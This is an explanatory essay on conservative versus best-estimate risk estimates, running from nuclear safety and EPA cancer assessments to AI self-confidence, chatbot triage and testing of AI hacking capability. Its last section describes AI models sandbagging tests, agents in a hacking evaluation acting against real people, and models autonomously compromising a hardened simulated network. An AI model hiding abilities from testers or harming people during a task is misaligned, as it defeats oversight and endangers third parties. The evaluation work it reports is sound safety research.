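| Chance of an accident when needed, normal operation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of an accident when needed, during maintenance | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk during maintenance, relative to normal | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Share of annual risk from 12 hours of maintenance | 12% | 58% |
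| Share of annual risk from 4 days of maintenance | 53% | 92% |

In normal operation both barriers have to fail, so the tenfold exaggeration enters the calculation twice and the risk comes out 100 times too high. During maintenance, with only one barrier in place, it enters once and the risk comes out 10 times too high. Removing a barrier multiplies the risk by 1/p, where p is the barrier's chance of failing, so overstating p tenfold understates this factor tenfold.

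El-Shanawany calculates each state's share of annual risk by weighting its risk by the time the plant spends in it. The twelve hours of maintenance are 0.137 percent of a year. With the cautious figures, maintenance contributes 0.00137 × 0.01, or about 0.000014, and normal operation contributes about 0.0001, so maintenance accounts for roughly an eighth of the total, compared with more than half under the best estimates.

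The cautious total is still too high, by a factor of about 48. If a regulator only wants to know whether the annual risk is below some limit, the error is on the safe side. But suppose the plant can either halve its maintenance time or make each barrier 10 percent less likely to fail, but not both. According to the cautious figures, better barriers would cut the annual risk by 18 percent and shorter maintenance by only 6 percent. According to the best estimates, better barriers would cut it by 14 percent and shorter maintenance by 29 percent. A manager who trusts the cautious figures will choose the less effective improvement.

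El-Shanawany's result depends heavily on the assumption that the barriers fail independently. Suppose a single event, such as a flood, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disabling both barriers when they are needed. If analysts include that probability with either set of barrier figures, 12 hours of maintenance accounts for about 11 percent of the annual risk, so the distortion is worst for plants whose barriers do fail independently.

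El-Shanawany compares the problem to a lump in a carpet, which comes up somewhere else when you push it down. He also suspects that using cautious figures for known faults leads analysts to think they have allowed for unknown ones. The world's reactors had suffered at least three severe accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, more than the risk models predicted. He accepts that this comparison is rough, since reactors differ in design and location, but it suggests that the models left out something important. He recommends reporting a best estimate with its uncertainty.

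### Caution in the UK nuclear industry

UK nuclear operators try to use conservative estimates only where they help. The Safety Directors Forum's industry guide *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) calls for them in design basis analysis, which checks whether a plant can cope with a specified set of faults. It recommends best estimates for probabilistic safety analysis, which adds up the risks of many accident sequences, and for the analysis of severe accidents. It describes the mean as the most useful kind of best estimate. This division fits El-Shanawany's arithmetic, because an overestimate does less harm in a check against a limit than in a comparison.

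Even in design basis analysis, only the overall result has to be conservative. If an analyst makes each of three inputs ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated radiation dose is 1,000 times too high. The guide suggests using roughly the 95th percentile for two inputs and the mean for all the others. For three lognormal inputs, each with a 95th percentile ten times its median, this rule gives a dose 266 times the median, at about the 99th percentile. With only one cautious input, the dose would be near the 96th percentile. The rule is much better than making every input cautious, but calculating the distribution of the dose is more accurate if the input distributions are known.

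Exaggerating the severity of an accident can also increase workers' radiation doses, by prompting extra inspections in radioactive areas. Suppose a leak has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and an inspection would halve that chance but expose the maintenance crew to 1 millisievert (mSv, a unit of radiation dose). If the analysis assumes that a leak would cause a dose of 1,000 mSv, the inspection appears worthwhile because it would prevent an expected 5 mSv. But if the actual dose would be 50 mSv, the inspection prevents only 0.25 mSv, a quarter of the dose it adds.

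The guide's examples come from real but unnamed plants. At one, engineers overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed a door interlock to keep people out. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened, because there was too little radiation to trigger the lock. At another, designers fitted a tank of hot radioactive liquid with four cooling coils, which cooled it too much, so operators shut two of them off. A later review found that one of the idle coils could have leaked and filled with radioactive liquid, which would have flowed outside the shielding when someone reconnected the coil.

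These examples show how excess caution can cause harm, but not how often it does. The guide says that too much caution is common, though it also describes the opposite mistake. One analyst learned that a building had two fires in ten years, argued that new precautions would prevent any more, and assumed a rate of one fire in 10,000 years. Estimates can also be mislabelled. One company routinely calculated both worst-case and best-estimate doses, which differed by a factor of about 200 for radioactive material taken into the body. A review of the assumptions found that the "best estimates" were already suitably conservative.

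### The case for cautious defaults

Finkel agreed with Nichols and Zeckhauser that uneven caution could distort priorities, but he thought critics were too ready to assume that official estimates were too high. Standard methods often ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from hot shower water. They also treated everyone as equally susceptible to cancer, although one preliminary study suggested that 5 percent of people might be about 25 times as susceptible as average. If an assessor removes a cautious assumption without adding these missing risks, the estimate may become less accurate.

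Some methods with a reputation for caution have underestimated risk. One is straight-line extrapolation to low doses, which many people regarded as the most pessimistic plausible method. For vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, a line based on high doses gave a potency nine times lower than a line based on low doses, because the enzymes that convert it into a more dangerous substance in the body can't keep up at high doses.

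Some evidence also suggests that the overall results were about right. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, Finkel reported that estimates from animal tests agreed fairly well, on average, with cancer rates among people exposed to about two dozen substances. The comparison covers only substances with good human data, and critics could object that it excludes chemicals that cause cancer in animals but perhaps not in people. The agreement also holds only on average, since the estimates were much too high for some substances and much too low for others.

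A cautious estimate can be more stable than the estimate that best fits the data. Finkel discussed two hypothetical laboratories whose results differed by a single tumour in one mouse. Their best-fitting estimates of risk at a low dose differed by a factor of 174, but their upper confidence limits differed by only 25 percent. Regulators have good reason to avoid a method so sensitive to one tumour. But this is a reason not to rely on the best-fitting value, whereas Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted to use the mean.

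When uncertainty is very large, an estimate can be far above the most likely value and still be below the mean. Suppose a risk is the product of three lognormal factors, each with about a 95 percent chance of being within a factor of 100 of its median. If the median risk is 1, the 95th percentile is about 700, but the mean is about 2,800 because a few very large possible values pull it up. A regulator who used the 95th percentile would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of four. Multiplying the three factors' 95th percentiles together gives about 86,000, which is still far too cautious.

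The strongest argument for fixed defaults is that a mean is easier to manipulate. To calculate a mean, someone has to decide how probable each theory is, and companies have a lot to gain from influencing that decision. If a chemical is dangerous under one theory but harmless at low doses under another, a company can halve the official risk by persuading regulators that the theories are equally likely. Finkel worried that this would encourage interested parties to keep producing new theories. In 1987, for example, EPA proposed cutting its estimate of dioxin's potency by a factor of 17, partly because the new figure was near the middle of the range between two conflicting models. Finkel argued that such a compromise makes little scientific sense, because a chemical either has a safe threshold or doesn't.

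Best estimates can hide value judgements too. In 1987 EPA cut its estimate for methylene chloride, a solvent, about ninefold after industry researchers developed a model of how mice and people process it. The model needed 46 biological quantities, and the reduction depended on using a single best estimate for each. When government researchers varied the quantities within plausible ranges, the 95th-percentile estimate was 1.5 times EPA's original figure.

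The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, supported EPA's use of default assumptions in 1994. It also asked the agency to explain the basis for each default and to set out when evidence would justify departing from it. That is a sensible safeguard, but the defaults don't have to be pessimistic. An agency could equally well fix a procedure for estimating the mean before it knows which companies will benefit. Finkel himself conceded that a pessimistic default gives a company no reason to pay for more animal tests if regulators will use only the worst result.

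Finkel and his opponents wanted similar reports of risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser asked scientists to give a range of estimates with a probability for each, though they admitted that some of these probabilities would have to come from expert judgement. Finkel wanted a full distribution, so that officials could choose openly how cautious to be. He added that even consistent central estimates would often rank uncertain risks incorrectly, and he suggested reporting the uncertainty in the ratio between two risks. A regulator could then see how likely it was that one substance was more dangerous than another.

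### EPA's change of course

The dispute has resumed at EPA. The agency's most recent cancer guidelines date from 2005, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Adios, IRIS*, but in April 2026 EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, issued a memo on the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a programme that estimated how toxic chemicals are. The memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), notes that EPA created IRIS in 1985 and that Congress never authorised it by law. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026) reports that Fotouhi told staff to review past decisions based on IRIS values and gave EPA's regulatory offices a bigger role in assessing risks.

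Fotouhi's objection is partly about compounding. ProPublica reports that he argued IRIS scientists stacked many conservative assumptions and produced values more protective than necessary. Salon's *A huge setback* (2026), which republished ProPublica's reporting, quotes Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and EPA. He said that companies could now cite the memo to challenge any rule or permit based on an IRIS value. EPA replied that the memo would not put people at risk and that changes to permits or standards would still require a public process.

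The arithmetic of stacking is sound, but it doesn't show which of the more than 500 IRIS assessments are too high, or by how much. That requires looking at each chemical, as EPA had already begun to do for formaldehyde. Zaleski (2026) writes in *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* that a December 2025 draft dropped the IRIS values after two advisory committees raised concerns about them, but still found that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk.

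Moving the work to separate offices could make comparisons harder. The American Council on Science and Health welcomed the end of IRIS but warned that different offices might now adopt different values for the same chemical. States may diverge too, since they must decide whether to keep standards based on IRIS or develop their own, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If one office uses upper bounds and another uses means, how dangerous a chemical appears will depend partly on who assessed it, as it did with lead and benzene.

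The formaldehyde draft also cited a May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science", which requires federal scientists to be open about error and uncertainty. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (September 2026) says the agency is still looking for opportunities to develop agency-wide guidance on applying the order. It doesn't specify whether assessors should give officials an upper bound, a mean or the whole distribution.

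## Deciding whether an AI system can be relied on for a task

A software engineer who gives an AI system a bug to fix relies on its ability, much as the site manager relies on the crane. She may release broken code if she overrates the system, and she will spend the afternoon on work it could have done if she underrates it. She can judge the system from tests, as she would a crane, but she can also ask it how likely it is to succeed. Whether she should lower its estimate depends partly on whether such estimates are usually too high or too low.

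### Models' estimates of their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python problems. They warned the models that failing after predicting success would be a very costly mistake. Every model still overestimated how many problems it would solve, though most did better than chance at predicting which ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

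*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks, which typically required changes to about four files. One copy of a model wrote each fix, and another estimated the chance that it would work. The second copy could read the code but couldn't run any tests.

| Model | Fixes that worked | Average estimate three quarters of the way through | Average estimate for the finished fix |
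|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

As Claude worked, its estimate of its success rate fell below the true rate, but the lower estimate did little to help people decide which fixes to check. Its confidence dropped on nearly all tasks, and by about as much on those it later solved as on those it failed.

Smaller models can be worse at predicting their own success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 to 41. The models lowered their predictions on the harder of two sets of tasks, but their actual success rates fell by more.

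Models do not always err in the same direction when they rate their own ability. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that on standard tasks, Claude's ratings were about 8 points too low on average and GPT's were almost exactly right. On hard tasks, all twelve models overrated themselves, by 17 to 60 points. A fixed deduction large enough to correct the ratings on hard tasks would make Claude's ratings on standard tasks far too low.

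A model's descriptions of itself may also reflect little inside knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour, such as how readily they flatter users, with what they actually did. The most advanced models were not detectably more accurate than small ones, and their self-descriptions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. The engineer therefore has little reason to trust a system's self-assessment over a record of its results on similar tasks.

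### What overconfidence does to decisions

Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for a correct solution, lost $1 for a wrong one, and could decline any contract. Each model could solve half of them, so a model that accepted all or none would earn zero on average, while one that accepted only those it could solve would average 50 cents per contract. The models' choices were mostly consistent with the probabilities of success they stated, but they did badly because those probabilities were too high.

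Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and, by the fifth contract, was accepting only about half of the offers. Its profits rose because it had become more cautious about acting on its estimates. Its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate and remained too high, and it got no better at telling which problems it could solve. GPT-4.1 had the same kinds of failures but hardly changed, and it earned about nothing.

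Because success earned $1 and failure lost $1, the experiment doesn't measure what overconfidence costs when failure is much worse. Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 95 percent when the true chance is 70 percent. With the $1 penalty, accepting the contract still earns an average of 40 cents. With a $9 penalty, the model should accept only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. It will accept this contract because its estimate implies an average gain of 50 cents, but it will lose an average of $2.

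### Lowering an estimate and correcting it

Asking a model to look for faults can make it less confident. Kaddour and colleagues told the second copy of the model to search for bugs before giving its estimate, which lowered the estimates by up to 15 points on average. With GPT, the estimates fell by 12 points for failed fixes and 11 for working ones, so the prompt had nearly the same effect as subtracting a constant. With Claude, they fell by 16 and 8 points, and with Gemini by 18 and 5. The larger drops for failed fixes suggest that the search found real problems, although neither model's difference was statistically significant on its own.

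For GPT, adjusting the original estimates to match past results cut the average gap between stated and actual success rates to 1 percentage point, compared with 30 for the bug-finding prompt. But GPT's estimates hardly distinguished good fixes from bad ones, so most of the adjusted estimates must have been close to its overall success rate of 35 percent. The engineer could conclude from them that GPT's fixes need checking, but not which ones to check first.

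Training can address both problems. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a text game about household chores. At each step the model output a confidence c that it would finish the task, and part of its reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so its expected value is highest when c equals the true chance of success. The average gap between the model's confidence and its results fell from 42 points to less than 12, and it completed as many tasks as before. Its confidence at the start of a task became a better predictor of failure, but still did not reliably distinguish good attempts from bad attempts at the same task.

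### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10 percent sure will therefore score higher on average if it guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

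They propose telling the model a confidence target, t, before each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. (The paper gives the penalty at a target of 0.75 as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.)

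| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80 percent sure should answer when the confidence target is 0.75 and decline when it is 0.9. Its confidence is the same in both cases, and the caution comes entirely from the penalty for wrong answers. If it also lowered its confidence to 70 percent to be safe, it would decline at 0.75 and give up an expected 0.2 points. The nine-point penalty at a target of 0.9 gives the same threshold as the crane operator's nine-to-one error costs.

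Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally match the harm it does, but that this harm depends on the user and the purpose. They would accept somewhat arbitrary targets if the instructions state them. One model can then do well at every target, whereas with a hidden penalty, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model.

To follow the rule, a model needs to know its true chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version, points out that the incentive doesn't ensure this. Models also don't reliably respond to the incentive. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models' stated confidence stayed steady, unlike that of the small models whose probabilities moved with the payoffs. But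 the models in this study still answered almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that they should have declined most.

Wang and colleagues then made the decision for the models, keeping an answer only when the stated confidence was above the threshold. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised all ten models' scores. Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale where never answering scores zero. But a cautious threshold gives little protection if the confidence estimates are inflated. All ten models still scored below zero because their stated confidence was far too high. Gemini's stated confidence averaged 89 percent and was typically off by about 50 points.

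A model that often declines isn't necessarily following the rule, either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models. At a target of 0.75, they declined 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91 percent. But with that line, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share they declined by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models declined more often as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

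### Two ways to get triage wrong

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage gives a patient less urgent care than they need, and over-triage gives them more urgent care than they need. Medicine tolerates much more over-triage because under-triage can delay or rule out life-saving treatment, while over-triage mostly uses time and money. In US trauma care, the American College of Surgeons' long-standing benchmarks are under-triage of no more than 5 percent and over-triage of 25 to 35 percent. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff mistriaged 32.2 percent of patients but under-triaged 3.3 percent, so over-triage was almost nine times as common as under-triage.

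Over-triage can harm other patients by taking staff and beds from them. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test for primary care in Nigeria, therefore scores models under several sets of penalties. One set gives a missed emergency a penalty of 50 units and a needless referral a small one. Another, meant for areas where the big hospitals are nearly full, gives a needless referral a penalty of 8 units and a missed emergency a lower penalty than in the first set.

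An AI triage tool can estimate risk accurately and still follow a cautious rule, but its developer has to either specify how bad each error is or let the tool determine this.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives medical guidance directly to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) compared its advice with the judgement of three doctors on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. Among cases with one clearly correct answer, it under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies, telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 83 of 128 cases that patients could have monitored at home, mostly by suggesting a scheduled appointment. Making all its advice more urgent would therefore have reduced under-triage but worsened over-triage.

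Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reused these cases to test whether such failures came from poor medical judgement or from the wrong priorities. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning. In one conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In another, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department. Some versions of this second question didn't mention how bad each error would be, while others said how much worse one was than the other, with ratios from 100:1 to 1:100. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as a needless visit, the model should send anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent, to the emergency department.

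All the models were good at ranking patients by risk. If you picked one emergency and one other case at random, the models compared in most detail would give the emergency the higher probability at least 95 percent of the time. The models differed much more in their decisions. ChatGPT Health had caught 48 percent of the emergencies and sent about 10 percent of the other patients to hospital. With no error costs stated, the other models in that comparison caught 94 to 100 percent of the emergencies and sent 12 to 28 percent of the other patients to hospital.

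Which of these is better depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common emergencies are. A model with the worst figures in those ranges would catch 94 percent of emergencies and make needless referrals in 28 percent of the other cases. On these 576 cases, it would miss about 4 emergencies and make 143 needless referrals, while ChatGPT Health missed 33 and made about 51. The model would be better if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless referral. If only 1 in 100 users had an emergency, a missed emergency would have to be more than about 39 times as bad.

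Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit. It then caught roughly 50 percent more emergencies without recommending more needless visits. Most of the more capable models shifted their decisions close to what the stated ratio implied. Claude models shifted in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly shifted when they weren't allowed to reason first.

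This is good evidence that a developer can make a model more cautious by stating how bad each kind of error would be, without telling it to exaggerate the risk. It's weaker evidence about what went wrong with ChatGPT Health, because that system's exact setup is secret and it did worse than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would lead us to expect, even at the same rate of needless referrals. The 64 emergencies were also variations on only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

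Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, too. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose its threshold by checking the model's probabilities against cases its own doctors have reviewed. If a missed emergency is five times as bad as a needless visit, the hospital should refer patients whose true risk is above 17 percent. If 17 percent of the patients to whom the model gives a 6 percent risk turn out to have emergencies, the hospital should set the model's threshold at 6 percent. The lower threshold corrects for the model's underestimate without adding caution.

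### What a test result covers

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. ChatGPT Health recognised them in all 128 responses. By the calculation used for NASA's test with 29 cracks, a perfect score on 128 independent cases would show with 95 percent confidence that the tool catches more than 97 percent of emergencies. But these were 128 versions of four conditions, and the tool caught fewer than half of the emergencies in the main test. Lowering the first score by any reasonable margin would not have predicted the second, so other conditions had to be tested.

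Zhu and colleagues built a harder test from real hospital records, in which models read a conversation with the patient and assigned one of five levels of urgency. GPT-5.6 chose too low a level for 37 percent of patients and Claude Fable 5 for 41 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3.3 percent for hospital staff, because the two studies defined under-triage differently. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, reported much lower rates. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7 percent of cases and over-triaged 5.3 percent. Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3 percent and over-triaged 7.3 percent, so it more often made the worse error for a system that users rely on to notice emergencies.

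### Should developers undersell a system to its users?

A developer who knows how often a system succeeds might still understate its success rate to users because some will trust it too much. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on chatbots' medical advice whether or not it is good, and studies in which people left out symptoms or misapplied correct advice. If such mistakes reduce a tool's accuracy from 90 percent in the laboratory to 70 percent at home, then 70 percent is the best estimate for home users, and reporting it is not a deliberate underestimate.

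Reporting a success rate below the best estimate helps some users and harms others. Suppose one system succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and another on 60 percent. A user loses 3 units by relying on a system that fails, and 1 unit by doing a task by hand when the system would have succeeded, so users should rely on a system only if its success rate is above 75 percent. One user takes the developers' figures literally, and another is too trusting and adds 20 percentage points to them. The table gives each user's expected loss per task, averaged over the two systems.

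| | Accurate figures | Figures 20 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| User who takes figures literally | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| User who adds 20 points | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The trusting user relies on the worse system if the figures are accurate, while the literal user does without the better one if they are low. Low figures may also stop working once literal users learn from experience to add the 20 points back. They will then overestimate the system of a developer who reports honestly, just as the site manager who expected shading was misled by an honest report.

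Disclaimers have a similar weakness. If a system is right 90 percent of the time and every answer carries the same warning, the warning doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose instead that the warning appears on only 20 percent of the answers, and these include 80 percent of the mistakes. Then 40 percent of the answers with a warning are wrong, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest, and users have good reason to take the warning seriously.

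A system can warn selectively only if it is less confident when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they badly under-triaged a patient than when they were right. Most of the other models with enough such errors to compare were at least as confident when they made them. Warnings also have to appear when needed. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line banner to people who mention suicidal thoughts, but in tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues it did so for only 4 of 14 case descriptions. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that users can't learn when to rely on a system that behaves so unpredictably.

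Understating a medical tool's capability can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If the tool correctly tells someone with stroke symptoms to go to hospital, they may stay at home because they have been told it is unreliable. A developer could instead publish the test results. In testing, ChatGPT Health recognised every textbook emergency but missed most of the asthma attacks. Publishing those results would warn people with asthma not to take its reassurance at face value, without giving people with stroke symptoms a reason to ignore its advice.

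## Estimating AI capabilities that could do harm

People want a medical chatbot to be good at recognising a stroke, but not at breaking into a hospital's computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. The cautious estimate of such feared capabilities is a high one, but the usual tests of AI systems tend to produce low estimates.

### Why a failed test proves little

An AI system that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability. The testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. A score is therefore usually a floor, meaning that the system can do at least this much under some conditions. Calling the system safe requires a ceiling, a level it can't exceed however skilfully people use it. An engineer can find a crane's limit by adding weight until it tips, but testers have no equivalent method for an AI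 system.

Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show the difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), by the security firm Irregular, reports an average success rate of 100 percent on separate network-attack exercises but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried the model on a different hardened network, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the model broke in on every completed run. The results don't contradict each other, because the targets were different and a setup error made AISI's easier. Irregular also described only the capabilities it observed. But anyone who took its result as the limit of what the model could do would have underestimated the model.

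Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model without the tools and software that an attacker would add "materially understates the risk". The firm sells cyber security services, so it benefits from alarm about attacks, but the argument is sound because attackers won't limit themselves to the testers' setup.

Safety precautions can also make a test less realistic. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute gave AI agents internet access in a hacking test because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the agents used this access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls before resuming.

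An AI system might fail a test on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for signs of this in 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the company's safety report, Mowshowitz objects that a system hiding its abilities might not say so in its visible reasoning.

As with the fruitless searches for Soviet missile sites, a failed test should lower an estimate more if the test was more likely to reveal the ability. Suppose a developer starts with a 50 percent probability that a new model could seriously help a hacker, and the model then fails a test for that ability.

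| Chance that the test would reveal the ability | Probability of the ability after a failed test |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 30% | 41% |

If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is nine times as bad as putting safeguards on a harmless one, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 10 percent. Only the best of these three tests brings the probability below 10 percent. Nobody knows the detection rates very well, but testers could estimate them by hiding a known skill in a model and seeing how often their methods find it, much as NASA tests inspectors with cracks of known size.

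Repeating the same test only reduces the role of chance. If a model fails 12 independent runs, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 22 percent. But at a rate of 22 percent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also leaves out anything the model could do with better tools.

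### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, although it had not established that the model required them. Its policy required ASL-3 for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so for Opus 4. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model and measures to block help with such weapons.

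The caution here was in the decision. Anthropic didn't claim that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon.

OpenAI did something similar with its "High" rating for biology, which is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August, it said it had no definitive evidence that either could do this, but would treat both as High as a precaution. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's, but the label is easier to misread because "High capability" sounds like a finding about the model, and people who repeat it can leave out the explanation. The Business Today headline *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* omits the doubt, although the article calls the model "potentially high-risk".

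In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of its forthcoming Astra model that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. By November, OpenAI had "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical for hacking, and High for biology and for AI self-improvement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for High and Critical biology, which helps readers see the basis for each rating.

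Anthropic was still using ASL-3 safeguards in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz agreed with this choice but thought the company's process was breaking down and might give the wrong answer for later models. One test was meant to measure whether the model could choose strategically when to take harmful actions, but Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability and had no other test to use. If a developer adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger, and its tests are too weak ever to do so, it will restrict every new model, including the harmless ones.

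### The hacking test of December 2026

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, it had no deliberate way in. AI models had to obtain an administrator's stored password data from the research part of the network without hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

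GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed; a technical fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

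GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 independent runs give 95 percent confidence that its success rate on this network is above 78 percent, by the same arithmetic as NASA's test with 29 cracks. Its success rate against a real company could be quite different, because some conditions made the test easier than a real attack and others harder.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on success, compared with a real attack |
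|---|---|
| No security team watching or responding | Raised it |
| Extra access to internal systems at the start | Raised it |
| A Windows feature that protects passwords was off | Raised it |
| Security updates were from before September 2026 | Raised it, compared with a fully updated network |
| The models' own safeguards were off | Raised it, compared with the public versions |
| No cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear |
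| No internet access | Lowered it |
| No human guidance, and room for better tools and bigger budgets | Lowered it |

A router error let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". The test is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do once they are inside such a network. It is much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside, and it doesn't show whether they could evade an alert security team.

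Switching off the safeguards, however, was the right way to measure the capability itself. Attackers may get around a model's safeguards, and anyone judging the risk from the public version can allow for the safeguards separately.

Engadget reports that AISI described its results as minimum capabilities and thought the models could probably do more. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. It had kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress was still faster than predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

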